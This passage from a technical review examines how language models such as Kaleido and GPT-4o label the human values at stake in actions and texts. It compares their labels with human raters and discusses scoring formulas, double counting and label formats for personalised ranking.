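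The annotators also reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, while crowdworkers in the first check suggested a missing value, right or duty only 0.35% of the time. Much of the difference is probably due to the questions, since the crowdworkers had to tick an optional box and write something, whereas the annotators answered a direct question about missing opinions. Many of the annotators' replies gave no details or did not fit the format of values, rights and duties. Even so, the 0.35% is only weak evidence that GPT-4's lists are complete.

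Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some groups were tiny, with seven Jewish, three Hindu and two Muslim participants. Two groups can also have the same average agreement while disagreeing about individual claims, as when conservatives and liberals each accept a claim that the other group rejects.

### Approving a label and choosing one

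Approving a label is easier than choosing one. A rater who sees "opposes" next to a plausible explanation needs a reason to disagree with it. Given only the action and the value, the same rater would have to work out the direction and might choose "either".

A comparison of Kaleido with GPT-4 shows how lenient raters can be when approving labels. On ValuePrism's test data, the 3-billion-parameter Kaleido model chose the same valence as GPT-4 only 80.8% of the time. If this rate also holds for the 700 items and each item has one correct valence, at most one model can be right on the 19.2% of items where they differ. Their accuracies can then add up to no more than 2 − 0.192 = 1.808. The raters' approval rates add up to 0.920 + 0.931 = 1.851, so under these assumptions the raters must sometimes have accepted two different valences for the same value and action. A rater could find both "supports"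 and "either" acceptable, but a ranking may add a full point for "supports" and nothing for "either".

Suggestions can also change the answers people give. In a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*) compared three kinds of help from language models with control conditions, using two models and two sets of texts. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Language models also appeared to perform better when scored against these labels. The experiment did not involve ValuePrism, so the size of the effect may differ there, but a check that shows raters the model's answer runs the same risk.

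In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) compared language models' ratings with labels that people had produced separately. They asked several models to rate 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign of the rating matched the human label in ValueNet, the collection of everyday situations mentioned earlier, 82.5% of the time. This is about ten percentage points below Kaleido's approval rate, but the texts and models differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the method of checking. The sign also differed between models for 48% of the items. Some of these texts may have had little to do with the value, so small differences in the ratings were enough to change the sign.

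For a personal ranking, a better check would show raters only the action and the value and let them choose from "supports", "opposes", "either" and "irrelevant". It would also include some values the model had rejected, to detect any it had wrongly left out. Kaleido's valence labels would probably score below 92% on such a test.

### The action score

Sorensen and colleagues designed Kaleido to describe the values at stake, but they also combined its labels into a score for each action:

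V(a) = R(v₁|a) · V(v₁|a) + R(v₂|a) · V(v₂|a) + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the values, rights and duties that the system lists for action a. R is the relevance of each item and V is its valence. Kaleido gives the valence as probabilities of "supports", "opposes" and "either". We can subtract the probability of "opposes" from that of "supports" to get a single number for a ranking.

The formula multiplies valence, which raters approved 92% of the time, by relevance, which correlates at only about 0.3 with human judgement. For example, honesty opposes lying to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it. If both valences are certain and the relevance scores are 0.9 for honesty and 0.8 for well-being, the lie scores −0.1. If the relevance scores are swapped, it scores +0.1. The relevance scores therefore determine whether the lie ranks above or below an action that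 scores 0, even though the valences are right in both cases.

Most of the irrelevant values have dropped out before this calculation, so the result depends on how well the relevance score distinguishes degrees of relevance among the rest. The correlation of 0.25 to 0.31 also measured this.

The original formula has no personal weights, although Sorensen and colleagues note that users can give a weight of zero to values they want to ignore. To use it for a personal ranking, we would multiply each term by the person's weight for that value. A mistake in relevance then has the same effect as a mistake in the weight. If Kaleido gives honesty a relevance of 0.5 when it should be 1, the ranking is the same as if the person cared half as much about honesty as she does.

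Relevance is also a poor substitute for intensity. R is the model's probability that a value is relevant. Honesty is almost certainly relevant to both the polite fib and the forged medical certificate, so the two could get the same label.

Kim and colleagues estimate intensity by having language models compare texts, usually two at a time, and choose the one that expresses a value more strongly. A statistical model then finds the strengths that best explain these choices. If two texts have strengths s and t, the first is chosen with probability eˢ / (eˢ + eᵗ). The models' signs still differed for 29% of the items, down from 48%, and agreement with the human signs rose to 86.8%. Kim and colleagues fit the strengths separately for each value, so adding a 6 for safety to a 6 for achievement requires assuming that the two represent equal effects, which they may not.

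### Accuracy on moral judgements

Sorensen and colleagues tested the action score on four datasets of moral judgements without training Kaleido on them. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to convert Kaleido's output into each dataset's answers. The table gives the accuracy before and after this recalibration. Delphi, unlike Kaleido, was trained for this task.

| Dataset | Always the commonest answer | Kaleido before | Kaleido after | Delphi |
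|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 63.1% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 82.9% |
| ETHICS | 51.6% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Moral Stories | 50.0% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 86.5% |
| Social Chemistry | 46.7% | 48.2% | 63.0% | 78.0% |

Before recalibration, Kaleido was barely better than always giving the most common answer on two of the datasets. The gain of almost 15 percentage points on Social Chemistry after recalibration shows that useful information in its output had been lost when the output was converted into answers. This problem may matter less in a ranking, which depends on the order of the scores and doesn't need a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable actions. But after recalibration, Kaleido still got more than a third of the Social Chemistry judgements wrong. The tests also cover whether actions are morally acceptable to people in general, so they don't show whether the score can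 rank one person's options.

The score gives some information about when people are likely to disagree. Sorensen and colleagues measured how evenly Kaleido's output was spread over its possible answers. With a suitable cut-off, this measure separated ambiguous from clear moral scenarios with 81% accuracy in one dataset, and controversial from uncontroversial actions with 70% accuracy in another. A ranking system could use it to find actions for which a person's own weights matter most.

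### Counting one reason several times

One of the example situations is "driving at the maximum speed of the road". Kaleido lists eight items, which come down to four considerations:

| Consideration | Items in Kaleido's list | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time | Efficiency | Supports |
| Safety | Safety; right to safety; right to life and physical integrity | Opposes, three times |
| Obeying the law | Rule-following; law-abiding behaviour; duty to follow traffic laws | Opposes, three times |
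| Freedom of movement | Right to freedom of movement | Either |

Suppose someone has weights of 0.6 for efficiency, 0.2 for safety and 0.2 for obeying the law, and every relevance score is 1. If each consideration counts once, driving fast scores 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = +0.2. If every item on Kaleido's list counts, it scores 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.6. An alternative with a score of 0 would rank below driving fast in the first case and above it in the second. For driving fast to score above 0, efficiency needs more than half of the total weight if each consideration counts once, and more than three quarters if every item counts.

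Repetition also multiplies mistakes. The "maximum speed of the road" could mean the speed limit, in which case the driver is obeying the law. That single misreading would give all three labels about the law the wrong sign. Each label would be off by 2, so the score would be off by six times the person's weight for obeying the law.

Kaleido's filter for repeated items misses these cases partly because it compares values only with values, rights only with rights and duties only with duties, so it never compares "safety" with "right to safety". It does compare "rule-following" with "law-abiding behaviour", but these have no words in common, and their score for similarity in meaning was evidently below the cut-off. Sorensen and colleagues chose the cut-offs that made Kaleido's lists most similar to GPT-4's, which contain the same kind of repetition. For the drive to the hospital, for example,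 GPT-4 lists both respect for the law and a duty to obey it.

These repetitions may be harmless in a list meant for reading. A right to safety belongs to other road users, while safety as a value could also concern the driver, and someone thinking about the decision might want to see both. The repetitions become a problem when a system adds them up, because the number of points then depends partly on how many ways a concern can be phrased.

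### Mapping thousands of phrases to one profile

ValuePrism contains about 4,200 different values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties. A person could not give weights to all 21,600 phrases, and a Schwartz questionnaire measures at most 19 values. The phrases therefore have to be mapped to the values in the person's profile before a system can apply the person's weights.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants chose and ranked phrases for the values behind their answers to questions about particular situations. GPT-5.4 then assigned each phrase to the closest of Schwartz's ten original values. The first-ranked phrase had a strength of 2 and the others a strength of 1. If several phrases were assigned to the same Schwartz value, the researchers used the highest strength rather than the sum.

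The same rule would work for the fast driver. The three safety items would probably belong to security and the three legal ones to conformity, and each group would count once. Efficiency is harder to place. Achievement may be the closest Schwartz value, but someone who wants to get home early isn't necessarily seeking success.

Keeping the highest strength leaves open what to do when the signs differ. For a driver who honks ten times after another car cuts him off, Kaleido marks safety as supporting the honking and the right to safety as opposing it. Both belong to the Schwartz value of security, so an average would give 0 and hide the mixed effect. A system could instead keep the strongest support and the strongest opposition for each Schwartz value as separate numbers.

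In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) mapped ValuePrism to the ten original Schwartz values so that they could train models whose predicted probabilities are reliable for each value. They had GPT-4o-mini score the importance of each Schwartz value from 1 to 5, based on the situation, the valence and the explanation. They kept every value that scored at least 4, so a phrase could belong to several values instead of being forced into one. This can bring back double counting, because a single reason may then add points under two values.

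Ten psychologists checked 3,000 of these assignments, 300 for each Schwartz value, and marked 95% of them correct. They only approved or rejected values the model had assigned, so the 95% does not measure how often the model missed a value. If mapping errors and valence errors are independent, approval rates of 95% for values and 92% for valence mean that about 87% of labels are acceptable on both.

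A "supports" or "opposes" label can also become misleading when the original phrase is mapped to a different value. In one of Parappan and Henao's examples, giving your life to save others is labeled as opposing universalism. The original phrase may have been something like "the right to life", which does count against the sacrifice. But universalism includes concern for the welfare of all people, and many would say that the sacrifice supports it. The mapping step should therefore include a new check of whether the action supports or opposes the new value, instead of copying the old label.

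ValuePrism's duties also cover values unevenly. Fewer than 0.1% of them fall under stimulation, so a ranking based on these duties would barely reflect what matters to someone who cares most about stimulation.

Kim and colleagues used Kaleido to generate candidate phrases, then reviewed and generalised them into 142 values, 107 rights and 158 duties. To place longer texts in a hierarchy of values, they had seven language models vote at each level. They accepted a category if at least five models agreed or if it led by at least two votes. Otherwise the models voted again with a neutral option, and people decided the remaining cases. Voting can filter out one model's odd choice, but not a mistake that most of the models share.

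### What has followed since 2023

ValuePrism and Kaleido are now three years old, and stronger models could probably write better labels. Reusing ValuePrism does not improve its labels. For example, Parappan and Henao added Schwartz values in 2026 but kept GPT-4's valences from 2023. ValuePrism's documentation limits it to research and advises against using it for real-world decisions or advice.

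In his doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) points out that ValuePrism describes values in only a few words and that many of its situations are moral dilemmas. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether models can adapt to a user's values, also describes this line of work as limited to simple decisions. Choosing between two jobs or planning a weekend involves fewer moral rules and more details than most of ValuePrism's situations.

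In his later work, Sorensen replaces the short phrases with written descriptions, which he also calls value profiles although they are not lists of weights. One language model reads a person's past judgements and describes the values that could explain them. Another uses the description to predict the person's judgements of new cases. The descriptions preserve more than 70% of the predictive information in the original judgements. This method needs no mapping to a fixed list, and it doesn't use a sum that could count the same reason three times. But it also doesn't label each pair of action and value separately, so a person who disagrees with a prediction can edit the description but cannot identify a label that caused the mistake.

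## Rater studies that compare language models with individual people

Most checks on ValuePrism asked people to approve labels that a model had already written. In a stricter comparison, people label the texts themselves without seeing the model's answers. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used this method with posts from the social network X. People disagreed so much that GPT-4o can look better or worse than a human rater, depending on whether we compare it with the crowd or with one person.

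### How people labelled the posts

The posts came from the feeds of 281 people in the United States who had installed a browser extension that copied the posts. After removing incomprehensible and explicit posts, the researchers used GPT-4o's rough ratings to draw a sample in which rare values came up more often than usual. Then 1,079 raters labelled 30 posts each, rating every post from 0 to 6 on all 19 Schwartz values. This produced 32,370 annotations on 5,211 posts, with six raters for a typical post.

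To save time, raters first chose whether a post emphasised outcomes for oneself or for others, then picked broader groups of values, and rated individual values only within those groups. Raters who disagree on the first choice may therefore end up rating entirely different values. This could happen with a post about a football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw gratitude towards people who inspire us, which the researchers interpret as dependability and caring, while another wrote that the post was about the player's success.

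The ratings don't show whether a post supports or opposes a value. The question in the tree was which group of values was most relevant "either in support of or in opposition to", so a post that mocks tradition can score as high on tradition as one that praises it.

### How much people disagreed

For each post, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare two raters' orderings of the 19 values. The correlation is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

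| A person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The consensus label of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus labels | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

These figures understate agreement. If two people each give a 1 to a different value and a 0 to the other 18, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is slightly below zero. If both give 0 to everything, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post is excluded. The researchers therefore use the figures only to compare the rows. Misunderstood definitions probably explain little of the disagreement, because all raters had practised on four posts and passed a short test.

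The gap between one rater and the average of the others was largest for caring and humility, at 1.62 points each, followed by dependability at 1.51. It was smallest for personal security, at 0.41. Part of this difference comes from how often each value appears. Raters differ little when nearly all of them answer 0, and posts that GPT-4o had not flagged for personal security averaged only 0.21 on it. The corresponding average for caring was 1.24.

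Humility was difficult for GPT-4o too. Human raters gave the posts it had flagged for humility an average score of 1.43 and the other posts 1.35, a difference that could be due to chance. For each of the other 18 values, the flagged posts scored clearly higher.

### Closer to the consensus than a single rater

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-4o from the same human ratings in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They needed labels for a system that reorders social media feeds by each user's values. Their prompt gave GPT-4o the definitions of the 19 values, two worked examples and any images in the post. On about 4,500 posts with at least four raters, GPT-4o's labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a single rater's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07.

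The table compares these errors with those of the fine-tuned model, which Epstein and colleagues tested on 1,496 posts held out of training. The two models were tested on different sets of posts, so each has its own column for single raters.

| Value | One rater | GPT-4o, prompted | One rater, test posts | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| Humility | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
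| Dependability | 1.49 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.92 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Achievement | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| Stimulation | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dominance | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Personal security | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| All 19 values | 1.07 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.76 |

Prompted GPT-4o did worse than single raters on achievement, stimulation and personal security. The paper's text lists hedonism instead of personal security, but its figures show GPT-4o ahead on hedonism, at 1.02 against 1.23 for single raters.

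A third study, *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern with a different set of values. The team built a library of 78 values for reordering feeds, drawn from six earlier lists. GPT-4o-mini labels each post 0 if it doesn't reflect a value, 1 if it reflects it weakly and 2 if it reflects it strongly. To check the labels, the team took two values from each list and had five people rate about 30 posts for each value. The model agreed with the rounded human average on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time. Its average error was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for single raters, and its error was lower than theirs on ten of the 12 values.

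This comparison favours the model slightly. Suppose the five ratings are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.6, which rounds to 1, so a model that answers 1 has no error. A rater who also answered 1 is compared with the unrounded average of the other four ratings, 0.5, and so has an error of 0.5. Epstein and colleagues also round the consensus for the model but not for the raters.

The sample may also understate how often the model misses values. Because some values are rare, Kolluri and colleagues chose equal numbers of posts that the model had labelled 0, 1 and 2. The model's precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.89 in this sample imply that people saw the value in about a fifth of the posts labelled 0. If the model flags a value in only 10% of the posts in an ordinary feed, and people see it in a fifth of the other 90%, recall falls to about 0.3. This estimate is rough because it rests on only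 about ten unflagged posts per value.

Before testing, the team also removed values whose labels depend heavily on the individual, such as "personal preferences". This suits a system that gives everyone the same labels, but it makes the test less informative about values people disagree on.

### Matching the crowd and missing the person

A model can beat individuals at matching the consensus and still be wrong about each of them. Suppose a person's rating is the sum of two parts:

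rating = shared part + personal part

Each person's rating combines a shared part, which is what people in general see in the post, and a personal part, which is how far that person departs from it. Averaging many ratings cancels most of the personal parts and leaves something close to the shared part. A model that predicts the shared part will therefore be close to the average, but it will miss the personal part of each individual's rating.

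For example, six people might rate a post 0, 0, 0, 3, 4 and 5 for caring. The mean is 2. A model that answers 2 matches the mean exactly, while each rater differs from the mean of the other five by 2.4 points on average. But the model's answer differs from all six people's own ratings, by 2 points on average. Using another rater's answer to guess a person's rating would be worse, with an average error of 2.7 points.

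The fine-tuned model was closer to the consensus than single raters were. It also agreed with individual raters better than they agreed with each other, although the correlation of 0.294 is still low.

A model that predicts the shared part of the ratings better than one person does should also predict individuals better than another person does. But GPT-4o without extra training had a smaller error against the consensus than one person did in one paper, and a lower correlation with individuals than another person did in the other. Differences between the prompts may explain some of this mismatch. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave the model examples and told it to count only support for a value, while the prompt in *Whose Values?* told it to count both support and opposition.

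The choice of measure probably matters too, because low answers have a small average error when most ratings are low. No rating is below 0, so a rule that always answers 0 has an average error equal to the average rating. Based on the averages for flagged and unflagged posts in *Whose Values?*, that error is between 0.37 and 0.47 for dominance and between 0.63 and 0.79 for interpersonal conformity. GPT-4o's errors were 0.60 for dominance and 0.90 for interpersonal conformity. If the averages from *Whose Values?* also hold for the slightly smaller set of posts that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used, this rule would have come closer to the consensus on both values than GPT-4o or a single rater. It would be useless for ranking because it gives every post the same label.

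The two-part model also gives a rough upper limit on how well a common label can match individual ratings. If we treat the correlation of 0.201 between people as the share of the variation that they have in common, a perfect common label would correlate with one person's ratings at √0.201, or about 0.45, and would account for about a fifth of the variation in them. The real limit is probably lower, because the same calculation predicts a correlation of about 0.33 between one person and the average of five others, while the study found 0.26 between individuals and the consensus.

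Agreement between people varied widely in other rater studies from 2026. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two of 12 annotators read each of 1,000 Russian texts and chose its main value from Schwartz's ten original values. The two chose the same value for 62.4% of texts, while each chose the label that two language models had agreed on for 78.1%. If the annotators departed from the models' label independently, both would choose it for 0.781², or 61%, of texts, and they did so for 61.1%. Almost all the agreement between people therefore came from texts on which both chose the models' label. They seldom agreed on a different value, as we would expect if the models' label were close to the judgment people share. The result may not extend to everyday text, because the study included only texts that both models had labeled the same way.

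*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) also reports higher agreement between an automatic judge and people than between people, but at much lower levels. For ratings of chatbot responses, kappa was 0.21 between the judge and people and 0.10 between people.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators labelled 240 texts written by GPT-4o and agreed closely on which values were present, with a kappa of 0.81. They agreed equally well when they also had to judge the text's stance towards each value. When raters agree this closely, each is near the consensus, so a model has to be very accurate to outperform a single rater. Outperforming a single rater is therefore a weak standard for values such as caring and humility, on which raters disagree widely.

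Most of these results come from GPT-4o, released in 2024, or from models of similar age. A newer model may predict the shared part better, but it still cannot predict the personal part without information about the person.

### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

Some disagreement may come from how people and models use a scale, since one rater's 3 may mean the same as another's 5. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim and colleagues avoid asking for absolute scores by having language models rank texts. To score a new text, the language model ranks it among five reference texts of known strength, from most supportive of a value to most opposed. It does this three times with different reference texts, and the same kind of statistical model described earlier for pairs turns the positions into a score.

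This made the labels more stable. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores that different models gave the same text fell from 7.1 to 2.8 points. Rewording the prompt changed scores by 2.3 points on average, down from 3.6. The models also put 84.2% of pairs in the same order as the human labels, up from 77.4%.

Kim and colleagues also collected new judgements from 25 people. The scores based on ordering differed from people's own ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct scores from four models differed by 2.1 to 4.2. People and the system agreed on the order of two texts 85.3% of the time. The method still produces one score for everyone, so it reduces differences in the use of the scale but not real differences of opinion.

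The order in which a model places options on a value is especially useful for ranking them for a person, because only the differences between options affect the ranking. If a model places every option 2 points too high on honesty, several labels may have the wrong sign, but every option's total rises by twice the person's weight for honesty and the ranking stays the same. Stretching the scale for one value can change the ranking, because it has the same effect as raising the person's weight for that value.

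### Predicting one person's labels

Epstein and colleagues tried to predict the personal part from 25 questions. They first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 pairs of post and value. They then looked for patterns in the disagreements using principal component analysis, which finds differences that tend to occur together. The 25 main patterns accounted for 86% of the variation. For each pattern, the researchers turned the pair that represented it most strongly into a question. Two of the questions are how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects pleasure and how far it reflects novelty.

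A separate random forest for each value (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees) then predicted a person's rating of a new post. It used the fine-tuned GPT-4o's labels for the post and the person's answers to the 25 questions. This raised the average correlation from 0.294 to 0.334.

The largest average adjustments were for humility (0.77 points), caring (0.66) and dependability (0.66), which are also the values on which raters differed most. None of the 25 questions concerns humility or dependability, so the adjustments for those two values must be based on a person's answers about other values. Those answers may partly reflect how readily the person sees any value in a post.

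The gain of 0.04 may overstate how much the questions would help with a new user. The researchers tested the forests on new posts but not on new people. Almost everyone's 25 answers form a unique combination, so a forest could learn to identify individuals from the training data. It could also have improved the common part of the labels, because it learned from about 3,000 posts, while the fine-tuning used 600. Training a forest without the 25 answers would separate these effects, but none of the study's five comparisons does this.

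### Common labels or personal labels

Given these findings, a ranking system can either use the same labels for everyone and personalise only the weights, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues do, or personalise the labels too.

Common labels are easier to measure and check than personal ones because many people can rate the same action, their mistakes largely cancel out, and anyone can inspect the result. The personal part of a rating may include a careless click or a misread post, and a system that learns from these would reproduce the person's mistakes. Each person in *Whose Values?* rated each post only once, so the study does not show how much of the disagreement would remain if people rated them again a month later. The modest gain from personalisation also suggests that better common labels might help as much. With common labels, a person who dislikes her ranking knows that only the weights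 are specific to her.

Personal labels matter for disagreements such as the earlier one about whether a tactful silence is honest. If the common label for the silence is "opposes honesty", someone who disagrees could lower her weight for honesty. But that would also make lies rank higher, and she may care a great deal about lies, so she needs a different label for the silence instead. Such disagreements may be common in everyday decisions, since raters differed most on caring, humility and dependability, and two of these concern how we treat people close to us.

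Personal labels can, however, count the same value twice. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, dominance and both kinds of security, how strongly people held a value helped to predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If the same happens with actions, someone who cares about achievement gives it a large weight and also tends to label actions as supporting it more. With a common label l, a weight w and a tendency b to see what one values, the value's contribution to the score becomes

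w · (l + b · w) = w · l + b · w²

Suppose accepting a promotion has labels of +0.5 for achievement and −0.6 for caring, and a person gives each value a weight of 0.5. With common labels, the promotion scores 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, so it ranks below an alternative that scores 0. If b is 0.5 for achievement, her personal label rises to 0.75 and the promotion scores 0.375 − 0.30 = +0.075, so it ranks first even though her weights are the same.

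This risk remains even if the label model leaves out the value questionnaire. The 25 questions in *Whose Values?* are about what people see in posts, but what they see depends partly on what they value. A designer could subtract the part of each personal label that the person's weights predict, but that might also remove real insight, since an ambitious person may know better than others which jobs lead to success. A simpler safeguard is to start from common labels and change one only when the person says that the action affects the value differently. The designer would ask about this separately from how much the value matters to her.

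### Predicting ratings from a written profile

The written value profiles described earlier avoid double counting, because a model predicts a person's ratings directly from the description of her values, without labelling actions first. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared these profiles with other information about a person. They measured how much each kind of information improves the predictions:

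information = error without it − error with it

Here "error" is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer. The researchers trained the predicting model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so the profiles had to work for raters it had not been trained on.

The study focused on four large datasets. Three contain people's answers to opinion surveys and their judgements of hate speech and toxic comments. The fourth is ValuePrism, where each "rater" is a value, right or duty instead of a person. The model's predictions were best when it was given a person's past ratings directly. Profiles came next and usually beat demographic information such as age and gender, except on the opinion surveys, where political affiliation predicted answers well. The main advantage of a profile over the original ratings is therefore that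 a person can read and correct it.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether shared profiles could replace individual ones by sorting raters into groups and giving each group one profile. With two groups, the shared profiles kept 60% of the useful information in the toxicity ratings and 51% in the opinion surveys. With eight groups, they predicted about as well as individual profiles on both. If people's value labels cluster in the same way, a system could offer a few sets of labels and assign each person to the closest one, which would need far fewer ratings than building labels for each person. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech, so their usefulness may depend on the kind of judgement.

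## Tests with changed contexts and mixed effects

A label of "either", or a score of 0, can cover four different situations. Four actions illustrate them through how they bear on caring, meaning the welfare of people close to you.

You take a job abroad to pay for your mother's treatment. The money helps her but your absence hurts her, so the action has a mixed effect. You phone a friend who is off sick. The call supports caring if she wants company and opposes it if she needs sleep. This effect is context-dependent, because only one of the two will happen and the description doesn't specify which. You refuse to lend your adult son his rent. The raters all know the same facts, but they disagree because some see a useful lesson and others see neglect. Buying a blue folder instead of a green one is irrelevant to caring.

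Suppose every effect has a strength of 0.8, and the possible facts and the raters both split evenly.

| Action | Support | Opposition | Average of support minus opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job abroad (mixed effect) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Phone call (context-dependent) | 0.8 or 0 | 0 or 0.8 | 0 |
| Refusing the loan (disagreement) | 0.8 for half the raters | 0.8 for the other half | 0 |
| Blue folder (irrelevance) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

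All four score 0 on a single scale. Separate scores for support and opposition distinguish the folder from the others, since it alone has neither. But after averaging, the phone call and the loan both score 0.4 for support and 0.4 for opposition, which looks like a milder mixed effect. To tell these cases apart, a system has to store the scores for each version of the facts and for each rater.

A total of 0 is wrong for the phone call, however the facts turn out. It may be fair for the job abroad, although a person who minds harm more than she values help would want to see the harm and the help separately.

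### What each label format keeps

In ValuePrism, GPT-4 used "either" for context-dependent and weak effects, and examples published by Sorensen and colleagues show that it also used the label for mixed effects. For instance, it marked financial security as "either" for declaring your full income to the tax agency, because doing so both costs money in tax now and avoids fines later.

Kaleido's explanations sometimes include effects in both directions, while its label gives only one. For stealing candy from a baby, the explanation for happiness is that the thief may feel briefly happy and the baby unhappy, and the label is "opposes". Few people would object to that label. But for gambling with your boss, the explanation for financial well-being includes a possible gain or loss, and the label is again "opposes", although the direction depends on who wins.

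The ValueEval 2024 data has two columns for each value, "attained" and "constrained". According to Touché, a 0 in both columns means that the sentence doesn't refer to the value, while 0.5 in both means that it does but the direction is unclear. The scoring doesn't preserve this distinction between irrelevance and uncertainty. The direction subtask skips the unclear cases, and it counts a classifier's answer of 0.5 and 0.5 as "attained" because "attained" has at least half of the total. Reporting uncertainty therefore scores the same as answering "attained".

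A signed score has the problem shown above, and so does the middle step of a five-step scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns", unless raters can also choose "not relevant".

Scales that measure how strongly a value is present can fail to record opposition to it. When GPT-4o scored social media posts only for their support of a value, a post mocking tradition and a post about the weather should both have received the lowest score. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label chatbot responses "value expressed" or "value unexpressed", with no separate label for responses that oppose the value. Those two labels were enough for their purpose of finding where a model represents values internally. In a ranking of actions, however, betraying a friend, which opposes dependability, would get the same label for that value as buying a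 folder, which is unrelated to it.

The table compares the formats, assuming that mixed and uncertain effects are evenly balanced.

| Format | Mixed effect | Direction unknown | Irrelevant | Opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports / opposes / either | Either | Either | Not listed | Opposes |
| Attained / constrained | One of the two | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | Constrained |
| Score from −1 to +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 0 |
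| Five steps, oppose to align | Middle | Middle | Middle | Below middle |
| Presence, counting only support | High | Middle | Lowest | Lowest |
| Separate support and opposition | Both high | Both middling | Both 0 | Only opposition high |

None of these formats records disagreement unless the dataset keeps each rater's label.

### Changing one fact

Researchers can test whether a labeller responds to context by changing one fact in a description and comparing the labels. Sorensen and colleagues gave Kaleido three versions of a situation: "Leticia kisses Marco", the same kiss when he doesn't agree, and the kiss when he is sick. Kaleido treated affection and consent as relevant in all three. It labelled consent "opposes" when Marco didn't agree and "either" in the other two versions. Health had little relevance except when Marco was sick, where Kaleido labelled it as opposing the kiss.

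These changes are correct, and the labels that should have stayed the same did. Marco's illness, for example, left consent at "either", since being sick doesn't show whether he agrees. But this is only one example. Sorensen and colleagues saw the same behaviour in other variations, but didn't report how many they tried or how often it failed. The changes were also easy to get right, because "doesn't agree" and "sick" almost name the values they affect, consent and health.

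Kaleido did worse on two less obvious cases in a random sample of ten outputs that Sorensen and colleagues published. For "high-fiving someone because their dog passed away", it marked compassion as supporting the action, with the explanation that it is compassionate to show empathy to someone who has lost a pet. That label would suit a hug rather than a high-five. Kaleido also marked showing a picture to a blind child as supporting the child's education and right to information through "visual aids". The parent might describe the picture aloud, but that is not part of the stated situation. In both cases, one detail reverses or removes the action's usual effect, but Kaleido gave the label that would fit without that detail.

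A labeller that always checks for reasons on both sides can make the opposite mistake and produce a reason where there is none. Sorensen and colleagues call this false balance. They wrote ten good and ten bad actions for which they could think of no reasonable objection or defence, and ran them through Kaleido. It listed nothing in favour of the bad actions and nothing against the good ones.

Even with no failures in 20 situations, the true failure rate on similar situations could be as high as about 14%, because at that rate a run of 20 successes would still happen one time in 20. The wording of many situations also rules out the competing reason, as in "killing someone without cause", "lying to someone just to hurt them" and "be generous when possible". Everyday options seldom have such qualifiers. Without "when possible", "being generous" might well oppose financial security, and a labeller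 would be right to list this.

### Entropy as a sign of disputed cases

Sorensen and colleagues used entropy, a measure of spread, to identify ambiguous and controversial cases. Their first test compared 680 scenarios designed to be ambiguous with 687 designed to be clear. The second used labels from crowdworkers, who estimated what share of people would agree with a judgement of an action. Sorensen and colleagues counted an action as uncontroversial if the estimate was at least 99% and as controversial if it was below 50%. They left out actions in between, where many ordinary disagreements lie, which made the task easier than sorting all actions. They also chose the entropy cut-offs that gave the best F1 scores, and a cut-off fixed in advance could do worse.

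A more basic limit of entropy for labelling is that it cannot distinguish a mixed effect from a missing fact or a dispute, because each can spread the probability over several answers. Entropy can also be low when the direction is unknown. If a model puts all its probability on "either", the entropy is 0. A system would therefore have to check the probability of "either" as well as the entropy.

### Choices and verdicts that change with the wording

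In the larger controlled tests from 2025 and 2026, models make moral choices or give verdicts instead of assigning value labels. The results can still show which changes in a description are likely to cause problems with value labeling.

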